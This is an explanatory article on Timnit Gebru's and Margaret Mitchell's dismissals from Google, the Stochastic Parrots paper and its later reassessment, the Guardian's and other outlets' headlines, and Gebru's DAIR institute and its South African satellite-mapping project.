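# The Guardian on Timnit Gebru's exit from Google and on critics of AI extinction warnings

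## The "Stochastic Parrots" paper and its authors

Computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied the harms of the company's own technology. Google removed Gebru in December 2020 and Mitchell in February 2021, after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. The Guardian, a British newspaper, reported both dismissals. It later interviewed Gebru and has featured critics who argue that warnings of human extinction distract from the damage AI already does. This account relies on other publications' descriptions of the Guardian's articles.

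Gebru was well known before the dispute. She had co-written a study that found facial recognition less accurate on women and people of colour, so its use can lead to discrimination against them, and had co-founded Black in AI, a group for Black researchers in the field. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) described the team she helped build as one of the most diverse in AI and one that peers envied for work that often challenged mainstream practice.

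A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, which lets it write. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future, but in the debate over AI it usually means extinction caused by AI. Present harms are damage that AI systems already do, such as biased decisions, exploited labour, false information and pollution. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the disputed paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, covers present harms and the harms they expected from larger models. It does not mention extinction, although the pause letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month halt to training the strongest models, cited it.

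The Stochastic Parrots paper began as a private Twitter conversation between Gebru and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Seven people wrote it, five of them at Google, according to Bender's slides for a later talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2022). The published version carries four names because Google did not let its staff appear as authors, and Mitchell signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The paper surveys existing research to make an argument and reports no experiments of its own, so its case depends on the strength of the studies it cites.

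### Energy and emissions

"Stochastic Parrots" first addresses the carbon emissions and expense of training language models. Its main figures come from a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and collaborators, who estimated that training one translation model, including an automated search for a better design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person accounts for about 5 tonnes a year. Strubell's team also estimated that a very small gain in translation quality required about $150,000 of computing. Bender and colleagues argue that this is unfair, because climate change hits poor communities first and those communities get little from English-language models. They ask whether people in the Maldives should suffer the environmental harm when nobody builds models of that size for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

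The 284-tonne figure was far too high. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, recalculated it from Google's own records and got 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less. Much of the gap arose because Strubell's team wrongly assumed full-size runs throughout the search, when Google's engineers had used a small stand-in task and scaled up only the designs that did well. That made the estimate 18.7 times too high even for an average organisation. Google's efficient chips and data centres explain the rest of the gap.

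The same researchers, however, calculated the emissions of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. Their formula for electricity is:

kilowatt-hours = hours × processors × watts per processor × data-centre overhead ÷ 1,000

Training GPT-3 took 14.8 days on 10,000 processors that drew 330 watts each, and used about 1.29 million kilowatt-hours, including a 10% energy overhead. At the American average of 0.429 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, it emitted about 552 tonnes, nearly twice the discredited figure and roughly as much as three round trips by a full passenger jet between San Francisco and New York. The figure in the Stochastic Parrots paper was therefore far too high for the model it described, but too low for GPT-3, which the paper also discusses.

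Most of the people who made the correction worked for Google, including Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, who had objected to Gebru's paper. They had measurements that outsiders lacked, and a reason to present the company's energy use favourably. They point out that training four of Google's large language models took less than 0.005% of the energy the company used in 2019. A year later, in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) argued that total emissions from training would fall if the whole field adopted the best available practices. Their forecast covers only training. Most companies spend more energy running a model for its users than training it, a possibility that Bender and colleagues had also raised.

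### Whose text, and who can check it

The paper's second argument is that each step of collecting a dataset from the web narrows the range of people it represents, although developers often assumed that a dataset drawn from the whole web must represent everybody. OpenAI built the training data for GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, by following links that people had posted on Reddit, a discussion site. A 2016 survey by the Pew Research Center found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and that 64% were between 18 and 29. For GPT-3, OpenAI filtered a much larger crawl of the web for pages that resembled those linked from Reddit, then added books and Wikipedia. Surveys found that 8.8 to 15% of Wikipedia's contributors were women or girls.

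The Reddit figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they describe the people who chose the links, and different people may have written the linked pages. But the users' choices still matter, because the filter for GPT-3 then favored similar pages from the wider web. Filters against offensive material can also distort a dataset. Google cleaned one by discarding every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, mostly related to sex, which also removes pages where gay and transgender people write about themselves.

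Mental illness is one example of how such text leads to harmful output. Ben Hutchinson, one of the co-authors whose names Google kept off the paper, had found with colleagues that texts about mental illness mention gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction disproportionately often. A language model predicts which words are likely to come next, so if "shooting" often appears near "mental illness" in its training text, the model gives "shooting" a higher probability after "mental illness". If a user asks for a story about a man with schizophrenia, a violent ending becomes more likely than real life would warrant. Such a story insults readers who have the diagnosis and confirms the prejudice of others, perhaps leading one of them to turn away a tenant with a mental illness. If somebody posts the story online, it can end up in the training text of the next model.

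The damage is harder to notice when the model is one part of a program that sorts people. If an employer used a model to score application letters, and a letter that mentioned past depression scored lower, neither the employer nor the applicant would learn why. The paper cites a similar real case, in which Perspective, a program for detecting abusive comments, rated sentences as more toxic when they named marginalised groups.

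Nobody can correct such patterns without knowing what is in the data, and the datasets were growing quickly. Google trained BERT, an early large language model, on 16 gigabytes of text; by 2021 it was training Switch-C on 745 gigabytes. Bender and colleagues use the term "documentation debt" for the result, a dataset that nobody documented at the start and that is now too large to document. Outside researchers who examined GPT-2's training data found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from forums that Reddit had banned. They could not do the same directly for GPT-3 because OpenAI had not released the data.

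### The parrot

"Stochastic Parrots" argues that language pairs form (the words) with meaning, but that the text used to train language models contains only the form. A model also lacks a speaker's intention and picture of what the listener knows. It joins sequences of words according to how often they occur together, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". The paper takes its title from this description, in which "stochastic" means governed by chance.

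People find meaning in a language model's output because they understand any sentence by imagining what its author was trying to tell them, and they do this just as readily when there is no author. "Stochastic Parrots" illustrates where this can lead with a 2017 Guardian report. A Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, whose translation software rendered it as "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. The translation was fluent, so nothing in it hinted at an error. The paper's authors expected larger models to make this worse, since longer stretches of fluent text would hide more mistakes.

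Bender and colleagues also thought that language models got their high scores on tests of language understanding by exploiting accidental cues in the questions. If so, work on bigger models was taking effort away from better approaches.

"Stochastic Parrots" asked researchers to weigh energy and money before starting, to collect only as much data as they could afford to document, and to imagine beforehand how a project might fail and whom it might hurt. It did not ask anyone to stop building language models. It acknowledged benefits, such as better automatic captions for deaf people, and suggested watermarks to make synthetic text detectable. It was firmest about programs that imitate people, which it called "a bright line in ethical AI development". By 2022 Bender judged, with reservations, that documentation had become more common, and that the development of large models had not slowed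 at all.

### Google's objection

Dean told Google's staff that the paper "ignored too much relevant research". He said it left out recent work on making language models more energy-efficient and on reducing their bias. Bender responded that she was "very open" to suggestions for other references. MIT Technology Review, which had obtained the draft, called the draft's list of 128 references notably long. The magazine found that the draft mentioned several efforts to shrink models and measure bias but argued that these were not enough.

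The published paper answers much of Dean's complaint about efficiency. It describes several techniques for compressing models and a movement for "green AI", but has little about efficient chips and data centres, which account for part of the error in the 284-tonne figure. Dean's point about bias is stronger. The paper discusses at length how researchers detect bias and why detection falls short, but has very little about methods for reducing it. Reviewers would normally ask authors to fill gaps like these. The academic conference considering the paper completed its first round of anonymous reviews before the dispute reached the press, and accepted the paper on 22 December 2020. In April 2021 Patterson and colleagues, including Dean, credited Bender and Gebru with raising "several legitimate issues".

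### The parrot claim in 2026

Language models have since done things that the parrot image did not lead anyone to expect. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026). The conjecture concerns the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that this number could grow only barely faster than *n*. The model constructed arrangements in which it grows at least as fast as *n* to the power 1 + ε, for a fixed ε greater than zero, and the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that ε can exceed 0.014. The construction takes less than five pages, according to Silicon Reckoner's *About that Erdős problem*, a blog post by a mathematician critical of how OpenAI announced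 the result.

A defender of the parrot image could say that the model only recombined what it had read. An article for the Mathematical Association of America gives this some support. It reports that the model used ideas mathematicians had already explored, and that its contribution was to assume Erdős was wrong and keep trying. The defence is weaker for another Erdős problem, which had been open for 60 years. Physics World reports that a language model dropped the probabilistic framing people had always used and reached a proof in less than a page.

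These results count against the paper's statement that a model stitches words together "haphazardly". They also count against the suspicion that models do well by exploiting cues in test questions, since an unsolved problem has no answer key that could have leaked. The warning about wasted research effort also looks weaker, though nobody can know what the neglected approaches would have produced.

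Whether the proofs refute "without any reference to meaning" depends on how meaning is defined. The authors tie it to a speaker's intention and to the world outside the text, and a program might prove theorems with neither, because a proof can proceed by rules about symbols. In 2021 they wrote that models succeed only at tasks that "can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". Under that definition they were right, but such tasks include research mathematics, so the claim places few limits on what a model can do. Developers now also adjust models after the training on text, using human ratings or automatic checks of their answers, so an argument that starts from text alone no longer covers the whole process.

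The paper's other arguments do not depend on how capable the models are. A model that can prove theorems still uses electricity and is still trained on text that over-represents some people. Readers still take its output for the words of someone responsible for what they say, and they have more reason to as the output improves.

Bender has held to the claim about meaning. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she writes that chatbots are at a fundamental level "only manipulating linguistic form", and that people who see reasoning in them may be misinterpreting a system that outputs likely next words. The article is dated January 2026, before the unit distance result. She argues that claims about a model's abilities are unsupported without a theory of how the system produces its results. It is reasonable to demand such a theory when the evidence is test scores, but whether a proof is correct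 does not depend on what produced it. Mitchell published an update on the metaphor the same year, and Salvaggio (2026) draws on it in a close reading of what he calls "an increasingly contested analogy".

Gebru's public criticism in 2026 has mostly concerned data, documentation and energy. She told Scientific American, for its profile *Timnit Gebru*, that her field had become "corporate-driven and sloppy", and that researchers neglected documentation and tested models on their own training data. In August she repeated the argument about web text in Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), saying that the internet "represents hegemonic views" and that Wikipedia is overwhelmingly Western and male. By November she was arguing that AI data centres are not really necessary, as Duran (2026) reports in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*.

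## Google's dismissal of Gebru and Mitchell, and how the Guardian reported it

Google's managers knew about the Stochastic Parrots paper for weeks before any of them objected. In October 2020 Gebru told Jeff Dean that she was drafting it, and he replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it", according to Simonite's *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021). She also told the communications department and Marian Croak, an engineering executive, who asked for a copy. Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October and received approval the next day, Vice reported. The authors then sent it to the conference.

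### The order to withdraw the paper

On 19 November, a week before Thanksgiving, Gebru joined a video meeting that had appeared on her calendar that afternoon. Megan Kacholia, a vice-president and the boss of Gebru's manager, told her to retract the paper by 27 November or take the Google authors' names off it. According to Gebru, Kacholia was vague about the reasons.

Kacholia then gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a document listing the paper's supposed faults, which he was to read to Gebru but not send to her. He read it to her on Thanksgiving Day. Simonite describes its contents from Gebru's memory and notes. The unnamed critics complained that the paper handled its topics "casually" and was too bleak, and claimed that Google had "engineered" its own uses of language models to avoid the problems. They suggested no specific edits. Google later said that managers had held back partly because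 they feared Gebru would spread the feedback around the company.

On 27 November, Gebru sent a six-page reply asking how she could revise the paper. Kacholia answered the following Monday and, Gebru told MIT Technology Review, asked her to confirm that she had either retracted the paper or removed the names.

On Tuesday 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In one, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise, she said, she would leave Google after she had time to make sure her team could cope.

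Gebru sent the other email to Google Brain Women and Allies, an internal mailing list. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* has the full text. She described the order to retract the paper and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because "there is zero accountability". She wrote that about 14% of the research organisation's hires that year were women, and that Bengio had reached 39% despite having no incentive to do so. She suggested looking for ways to put pressure on Google from outside, but did not mention resigning.

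Kacholia replied on Wednesday 2 December. Gebru posted the reply on Twitter, and Heavy's *A Top Google AI Researcher Says She Was Fired Because of Email* reproduces it. Kacholia refused the conditions, wrote that Google respected Gebru's "decision to leave Google as a result", and accepted her resignation "immediately, effective today". She gave the mailing-list email as the reason for the haste, saying parts of it were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru was on a road trip and heard the news from one of her staff.

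### Resigned or fired

Gebru said that Google had fired her. Dean told staff the next morning that she had resigned, and Google has kept to that.

Dean and Gebru gave nearly the same account of her offer to leave Google at a later date, still to be agreed. Dean wrote that if Google refused her demands, "she would leave Google and work on an end date". Gebru's version, in tweets quoted in Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*, was "if not then I can work on a last date". She added that she had not resigned and had meant to discuss it after her vacation.

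Kacholia's message shows that Google chose the day Gebru left and cited her conduct as the reason. Most people would call that firing, even when the employee has already offered to go. Google can fairly say that Gebru had written that she would leave if it refused what she asked for, and that it refused. That shows she would probably have left at some point, but not that she chose to leave on 2 December. Dean did not mention in his email to staff that Google had brought the date forward.

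Dean's email also weakens his own complaint about procedure. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before the deadline, though Google requires two weeks' notice, and had not waited for reviewers. Yet he also wrote that "it was approved for submission and submitted". The authors therefore had permission, and his objection is to how quickly somebody at Google gave it. Gebru's colleagues disputed that Google enforced the two-week rule, citing data on its internal reviews. Gebru said she had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers. She had also alerted the public relations and policy staff before writing it, and in two months had heard nothing from them except requests for updates.

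No document shows conclusively why Google acted as it did. Dean wrote that he and Kacholia had made the decision about the paper, but Google would not tell Gebru whom they had consulted. One employee who knew the review process told Simonite that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising. Others suspected that rival teams, which had closer ties to Google's products, thought the Ethical AI team was intruding on their work.

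Gebru's history with her managers may also have counted against her. She and a colleague had warned Dean about a male researcher previously accused of sexual harassment. The man's lawyers later accused the two women of defamation, and Google's lawyers told the women to find their own lawyers. In the summer of 2020 she rebuked colleagues on a mailing list for ignoring her warning about a new text generator. One Google researcher called her behaviour "very far outside the norm". Gebru agreed the argument had become heated but thought it had done some good. Even some people who disapproved of her conduct thought Google had handled her exit badly.

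### The protest letter

Google Walkout for Real Change, the group behind a 2018 staff protest over sexual harassment, published an open letter in Gebru's support. Its signers asked Dean and the others responsible to explain their decision to the Ethical AI team and the public. They also wanted Google Research to commit to academic freedom.

Data Center Dynamics reported an early count of 415 Google employees and 521 outsiders. *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* (Kahn, 2020) reported that more than 1,400 people had signed by mid-morning in California on 4 December, nearly 600 of them at Google. Six days later the count was more than 1,200 employees and 1,500 academics, according to CJR's *Google silences and then fires a Black artificial-intelligence expert* (2020). By 15 December, MIT Technology Review was reporting over 2,600 employees and 4,300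 others. The highest count, in a later petition by the campaign group No Tech For Tyrants, is 2,695 employees and 4,302 others, or 6,997 people in all.

The number of signers is good evidence of anger at Google. But most of them knew only what Gebru, Dean and the press had told them, so it is poor evidence about who was right.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, promised on 9 December to look into what had happened. He wrote that the company had to accept responsibility because a prominent Black woman had "left Google unhappily". Gebru objected that he was sorry for how things had turned out, not for what Google had done to her. A week later, members of her team sent management a list of demands. Eidelson and Bergen (2020) reported in *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher* that they wanted Kacholia removed from their reporting line. They also wanted Gebru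 back.

### Mitchell's search and dismissal

Mitchell stayed at Google and criticised it in public. She published a document that blamed racism and sexism for Gebru's firing, and she wrote a small program to search her work email for evidence of discrimination. Reports differ on what it searched. Simonite's sources said that it retrieved notes Mitchell had kept in her own account. Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) reports that it looked through "her messages", but a later Axios report refers more broadly to "corporate correspondence". The difference matters because collecting one's own notes is easier to defend than searching other people's mail.

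By 20 January 2021 Google had locked Mitchell out of its network. The company said its systems had done so automatically after an account "exfiltrated thousands of files and shared them with multiple external accounts", according to Kahn (2021), in *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher*. Google fired her on 19 February. It said a review had confirmed several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, and that she had taken "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees".

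Both accounts could be true. A search for evidence of discrimination would easily turn up messages about named colleagues, which Google could describe as private data, and someone who expected to lose her account might want copies elsewhere. But Google did not publicly identify the files or the people who received them. Mitchell declined to comment that day, telling VentureBeat only that she was "confused and hurting". Her lawyers later said that Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity.

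The evidence is therefore thinner than in Gebru's case, where anyone can read Kacholia's own explanation. The Alphabet Workers Union, which Mitchell had joined, said in January that it was "concerned" about retaliation. Google had a motive to retaliate, but that does not disprove the security violation, and Google could have retaliated even if the violation was real.

### What Google changed

On 18 February, the same week it fired Mitchell, Google responded to the dispute by putting Croak in charge of its work on responsible AI, reporting to Dean (Grant and Bass, 2021). The reorganisation covered ten teams, including the Ethical AI team, and some of that team's members learned of it from the press. Croak, who is Black, was known for pioneering work on internet voice calls, and none of her research dealt directly with AI ethics. Gebru had confided in Croak and said it was "incredibly hurtful"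 to see her lend legitimacy to what Dean had done.

The next day Dean told staff that the inquiry into Gebru's exit was over. Google did not release the findings. It did announce several changes:

- The pay of vice-presidents and above would depend partly on diversity goals.
- The company would follow new procedures when an employee's exit was sensitive.
- It would double the number of human resources staff who work on keeping employees.
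- It would streamline the process for publishing research.

Dean wrote that Google should have handled the situation "with more sensitivity" and that he was sorry, but NDTV noted that he did not apologise to Gebru directly. According to The Hill's *Google AI head apologizes for dismissal of top researcher* (2021), Gebru replied that Google was now adopting things she had "presumably got fired asking for", without holding anyone accountable. Google fired Mitchell within hours of Dean's message.

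Despite the promise to streamline publication, work on sensitive or commercial topics would now need more input from lawyers and product teams, a Google source told Simonite. Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, had already complained internally that company lawyers had altered another paper on language models to play down the problems it reported and remove references to Google's own technology.

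Google also faced consequences outside the company. Nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Pichai to question the company's commitment to preventing harm from AI. The conference that had accepted the Stochastic Parrots paper dropped Google as a sponsor, and Luke Stark, a Canadian academic, turned down a $60,000 grant from Google. Bengio left for Apple after 14 years of AI work at Google.

### The Guardian's headlines and other outlets'

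Julia Carrie Wong wrote the Guardian's report on the protest over Gebru. Its headline appears on a Google News page with ten others about the dispute. The table compares seven of those eleven headlines with Fortune's.

| Outlet | Headline | Who acts | Is "fired" stated or attributed? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | More than 1,200 Google workers condemn firing of AI scientist Timnit Gebru | Google workers | Stated | None |
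| NBC News | Google workers mobilize against firing of top Black female executive | Google workers | Stated | None |
| Fortune | Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher | Google's critics | Stated | None |
| The Verge | Google fires prominent AI ethicist Timnit Gebru | Google | Stated | None |
| The Washington Post | Google fires AI researcher Timnit Gebru over critical email | Google | Stated | The email |
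| The New York Times | Google Researcher Says She Was Fired Over Paper Highlighting Bias in A.I. | Gebru | Attributed | The paper |
| Bloomberg | Google's Co-Head of Ethical AI Says She Was Fired for Email | Gebru | Attributed | The email |
| Wired | A Prominent AI Ethics Researcher Says Google Fired Her | Gebru | Attributed | None |

Six of the eleven headlines on the Google News page report the firing as Gebru's claim, and four, including the Guardian's, state it as fact. MIT Technology Review avoided the word and wrote that the research paper "forced" her out. In using "firing", the Guardian took Gebru's side on the point Google disputed, although the firing is also what the workers were condemning. Kacholia's message gives good grounds for using the word.

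The Guardian led with the protest rather than the paper, the email or diversity, probably largely because of timing. Fortune had counted nearly 600 Google signers on the morning of 4 December, so the Guardian's headline, which gave more than 1,200, must have come later, when Gebru's exit was no longer news. NBC News and Fortune also led with the protest, but they mentioned that Gebru is Black, and the Guardian's headline did not.

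None of this shows how much space Wong's article gave to Google's account. Headlines are short, and they can differ considerably within one newspaper. Another Washington Post headline, on an article by the same two reporters, describes Gebru as "one of a few Black women in the field" and attributes the claim that she was fired to her.

Wong gave her own opinion on Twitter, contrasting Gebru's treatment with that of Andy Rubin, a former Google executive. She wrote that the company "gave" Rubin $90m and "a hero's farewell" after allegations of sexual misconduct, which he has denied. Gebru, she wrote, was "unceremoniously fired for a somewhat critical email", a remark CJR quoted in its review of the coverage. The payment to Rubin had set off the 2018 walkout, which Gebru joined, and Gebru made a similar comparison herself in December.

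The contrast is a fair criticism of how Google treated the two departures. It is less fair as an account of why Gebru left, because it omits the paper and her offer to leave. The tweet shows that the Guardian's reporter sympathised with Gebru, but it is not evidence of what the reporter put in her article.

Headlines about Mitchell varied much less, since Google confirmed that it had fired her. The Guardian's was "Google fires Margaret Mitchell, another top researcher on its AI ethics team". Axios used "Google fires another AI ethics leader", and Fortune's, on a report by Kahn (2021), was "Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group". All three present the firing as Google's action and leave out the files and Mitchell's search. The word "another" also implies that Google had fired Gebru, which the company still denied.

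## Gebru's institute and her 2023 interview with the Guardian

Gebru announced the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) on 2 December 2021, exactly a year after Google dismissed her. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) describes it as a response to big technology companies' influence over AI research. "Distributed" means that staff work from their own communities without having to move to Silicon Valley. Two years later the team was spread over 14 countries.

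In the Associated Press' *Ex-Google AI skeptic Timnit Gebru starts anew* (2022), Gebru said she knew many large technology companies would blacklist her, and that she no longer wanted to work for the others. At Google she had spent much of her time trying to change how colleagues behaved, for instance by writing to the organisers of a workshop with about 15 participants, all men. She now wanted to put that energy into building things and supporting people who already agreed with her.

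### How DAIR chooses its questions

DAIR's seven principles are community, trust and time, knowledge production, redistribution, accountability, interrogating power, and imagination. Its researchers mostly study communities they belong to. Adrienne Williams, a former Amazon delivery driver, studies how Amazon pays its workers. Krystal Kauffman, another member, leads Turkopticon, which campaigns for people who do data work for AI companies. Gebru also wants researchers to pay or credit the people they study. DAIR does not assume that AI is the answer to a problem, and aims to "block it when it creates more harm than good".

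Google sold language models, and its managers could order Gebru to withdraw a paper about the dangers of such models. DAIR has no such product to protect, so its managers lack that motive to suppress research. But a researcher who belongs to a community may hesitate to publish something that embarrasses her neighbours or undercuts a campaign her institute supports.

### Foundation money

DAIR began with $3.7 million. Its launch statement names the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundations as funders. Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group* (2021) also lists the Rockefeller Foundation, whose own announcement, *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022), puts its share at nearly $200,000. TIME's *Why Timnit Gebru Isn’t Waiting for Big Tech to Fix AI's Problems* (2022) called this a novel way to fund AI research, because Silicon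 Valley money often determines what universities study as well as what companies do.

Gebru did not think the institute made her safe. In an opinion piece for the Guardian, which Tech Brew quoted six days after the launch, she wrote that the technology leaders who push out people like her also "control big philanthropy and the government's agenda for the future of AI research". She said that if she antagonised a funder, she would put her colleagues' jobs at risk as well as her own. She asked for government money dedicated to independent AI research. But by her own account, the same leaders influence the government, so public money would help only if they had no say in who received it.

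Gebru returned to the problem of DAIR's dependence on charitable funding in December 2023, in a post for the institute's second anniversary. She was confident that DAIR would one day take a position that angered somebody powerful in the charity world. "So far, we have been lucky," she wrote. She hoped to try other sources of income over the next two years and asked readers for suggestions. DAIR had planned at its launch to earn money by consulting on AI ethics, but it says on its website that it is still "figuring out if there are services we can provide".

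Foundations have remained important to DAIR. Two Ford Foundation grant records, *Core support to the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* and *General Support*, show $1.1 million approved in August 2023 and $1.25 million in April 2025. The second grant ran until September 2026. The MacArthur Foundation lists another $800,000 in 2025 in *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*. These grants support the institute as a whole rather than a particular study, so DAIR chooses its own research, though a foundation can still decline to renew.

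DAIR has taken at least one position that could have cost it money. In 2023 it was among the first institutes to issue a statement on the war in Gaza, which Gebru calls a genocide. The Ford and MacArthur foundations both gave DAIR grants afterwards. This is some evidence that they tolerate such positions, although neither foundation was the target of the criticism.

### Mapping South Africa's townships

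One of DAIR's first projects used satellite images to study the legacy of apartheid. The Group Areas Act of 1950 forced Black, Coloured and Indian South Africans out of the cities and into townships, where the government gave them small plots of land. South Africa repealed its apartheid laws in 1991, but many townships still lie next to wealthy suburbs. The census puts both in one category, "formal residential". The government uses the census to allocate public spending, so poor townships can lose out on clinics and schools, as MIT Technology Review's *How satellite images and AI could help fight spatial apartheid* (2024) explains. Raesetje Sefala, who grew up in a township, wanted to know how these neighbourhoods were changing.

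For *Constructing a Visual Dataset to Study the Effects of Spatial Apartheid*, Sefala, Gebru and colleagues (2021) collected 6,768 satellite images taken between 2006 and 2017. They labelled the 550 from 2011, which cover all of South Africa. Government maps showed how each area was used but did not separate townships from suburbs. So ten graduate students, at least one from each of the nine provinces, went through all 1,655 places that contained "formal residential" areas and marked the townships, often checking with relatives. A place counted as a township if three students agreed, or if one student and an outside source such as Wikipedia did.

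The team then trained a neural network to assign every pixel in an image to a type of land. Its first version got 61% of pixels right, which sounds better than it was. Farmland made up 57% of the training pixels, so a model could score well by guessing "farm" most of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for lucky guesses, exposed the problem:

kappa = (accuracy − accuracy expected by chance) ÷ (1 − accuracy expected by chance)

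A kappa of 1 means perfect labelling and 0 means no better than chance. The first model scored 0.015, which implies that chance alone would have given about 60% accuracy.

To fix this, the researchers added a record of South Africa's 12.5 million buildings. They drew a circle around each building, large enough for a suburban house and its yard, and treated everything outside the circles as background. Accuracy rose to 93% and kappa to 0.63. Many remaining errors involved buildings that even a person could not tell apart from above, such as farmhouses and the houses on smallholdings. When the team merged its twelve categories into four (wealthy, non-wealthy, non-residential and background), kappa reached 0.76. Models trained on eight provinces labelled the ninth with 81 to 86% accuracy.

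Sefala and colleagues applied the model to Gauteng, one of the most populous provinces. They estimated that about 90% of the land vacant in 2011 was still vacant in 2017. Of the vacant land built on in that period, about 60% had become wealthy neighbourhoods and 30% non-wealthy ones. Tech Brew wrongly reported that most of the vacant land had become wealthy homes.

The percentages are uncertain because the researchers had no labels for 2017 to check the model against, and the images from the two years differed in resolution. The model also classified only about 45% of the pixels in wealthy neighbourhoods as still wealthy six years later. Neighbourhoods rarely change that quickly, so many of the apparent changes are probably errors. The general trend is more believable, because a separate study of Gauteng also found that wealthy housing dominated new construction.

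Sefala later told MIT Technology Review that more than 70% of South Africa's land was vacant. In the dataset, "vacant" covers any land without buildings, including fields, so the figure does not measure how much land is free for housing. The four final categories also no longer separate townships from villages and informal settlements, although the original concern was the difference between townships and suburbs.

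In January 2024 DAIR shared the data with the Human Sciences Research Council, a South African policy institute that was advising the government on budgets for HIV treatment. Other users must fill in a request form and agree not to use the data commercially. The researchers feared that insurers might use it to charge poor areas more, or that armed forces might use it to choose targets.

When the Associated Press asked Gebru for projects that might not have happened elsewhere, she named this one, because Sefala was studying her own community. It is a good example of people studying their own communities but a weak test of DAIR's independence. The work began before DAIR existed, as Sefala's master's dissertation, *Using satellite images and computer vision* (2020), shows. Google helped pay for the work with a research award and computing credits, one of the authors worked there, and nothing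 in the results threatened a Google product.

### The interview with John Harris

Gebru's independence mattered more when she spoke about the industry. Harris (2023) interviewed her for the Guardian in *‘There was all sorts of toxic behaviour’*. The rest of the headline mentions "her sacking by Google", so the newspaper again stated as fact what Google disputed. The summary below it says she lost her job "after pointing out the inequalities built into AI", but omits the email that Google gave as its reason and her offer to leave. Neither the headline nor the summary mentions DAIR.

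Pringle (2023) reported on the interview for Fortune on 22 May, the day it appeared, in *Ousted Google ethics executive sees A.I. as a ‘gold rush’*. "It feels like a gold rush. In fact, it is a gold rush," Gebru told Harris, adding that many of those making money were not "the people actually in the midst of it". She did not expect companies to restrain themselves without outside pressure. "We need regulation and we need something better than just a profit motive," she said.

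She also objected to talk of AI as if it developed by itself. In her view, the idea that language models might develop minds of their own "ascribes agency to a tool rather than the humans building the tool", and lets the builders blame the tool for what it does. People can decide not to build these systems. Even if a system behaves in ways its makers did not foresee, they still chose to build and release it. The public does not make that choice directly, so Gebru's argument depends on regulation and on people getting organised.

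A year earlier, she had told the Associated Press that regulation should require companies to prove their products are not causing harm, as drug companies do, instead of requiring citizens to prove harm. According to TIME, she also told European lawmakers that the best AI safeguard was "curbing the power of the companies who develop it", and she called for stronger legal protection for technology workers who speak up.

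The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a drug company tests a medicine for a stated use, while people use a chatbot for almost anything, so no trial could cover every use. In her later proposals, Gebru avoids this problem by rejecting systems that do everything.

### Small models for particular jobs

Before the India AI Impact Summit of 2026, Gebru set out her alternative in an interview with the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. She argued that a system with no defined task is "never going to be safe". Her example was Whisper, OpenAI's program for transcribing and translating speech, which doctors have used for patient notes. It had turned a remark about a necklace into one about a "terror knife" and a killing. She said older speech recognition programs made mistakes but did not invent whole passages.

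Gebru wants many organisations to build small models, each for a particular purpose. Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, for instance, collects recordings and builds tools to revive the Māori language. It refused to license its data to an American company because its work has to serve Māori people first. Lesan, a translation company run by DAIR fellow Asmelash Teka, works on Ethiopian languages, and Ghana NLP works on Ghanaian ones.

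These groups struggle to find money and customers. When Meta announced a model that translates 200 languages, 55 of them African, investors told some small companies to close. Potential customers asked the companies to come back when they covered more languages. Gebru proposes a federation in which the groups share data and offer customers a single interface for all their languages. Each group would keep its knowledge of local politics and usage, which matters when word choice can signal ethnic allegiance. Translating between an Ethiopian and a Ghanaian language would still be hard, because neither group would have much text in both.

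Computing power is the other obstacle. DAIR is building its own small data centre so that it and similar groups do not have to rent from Amazon or Google. Gebru put the price at $400,000, against almost $2 million a year for equivalent cloud services. At those prices the machines would pay for themselves in under three months of full use, not counting electricity and maintenance. DAIR, which started with $3.7 million, could not have afforded to rent on that scale. Gebru told Scientific American that "constraints breed innovation" and that Te Hiku Media had inspired the approach by building its own cluster.

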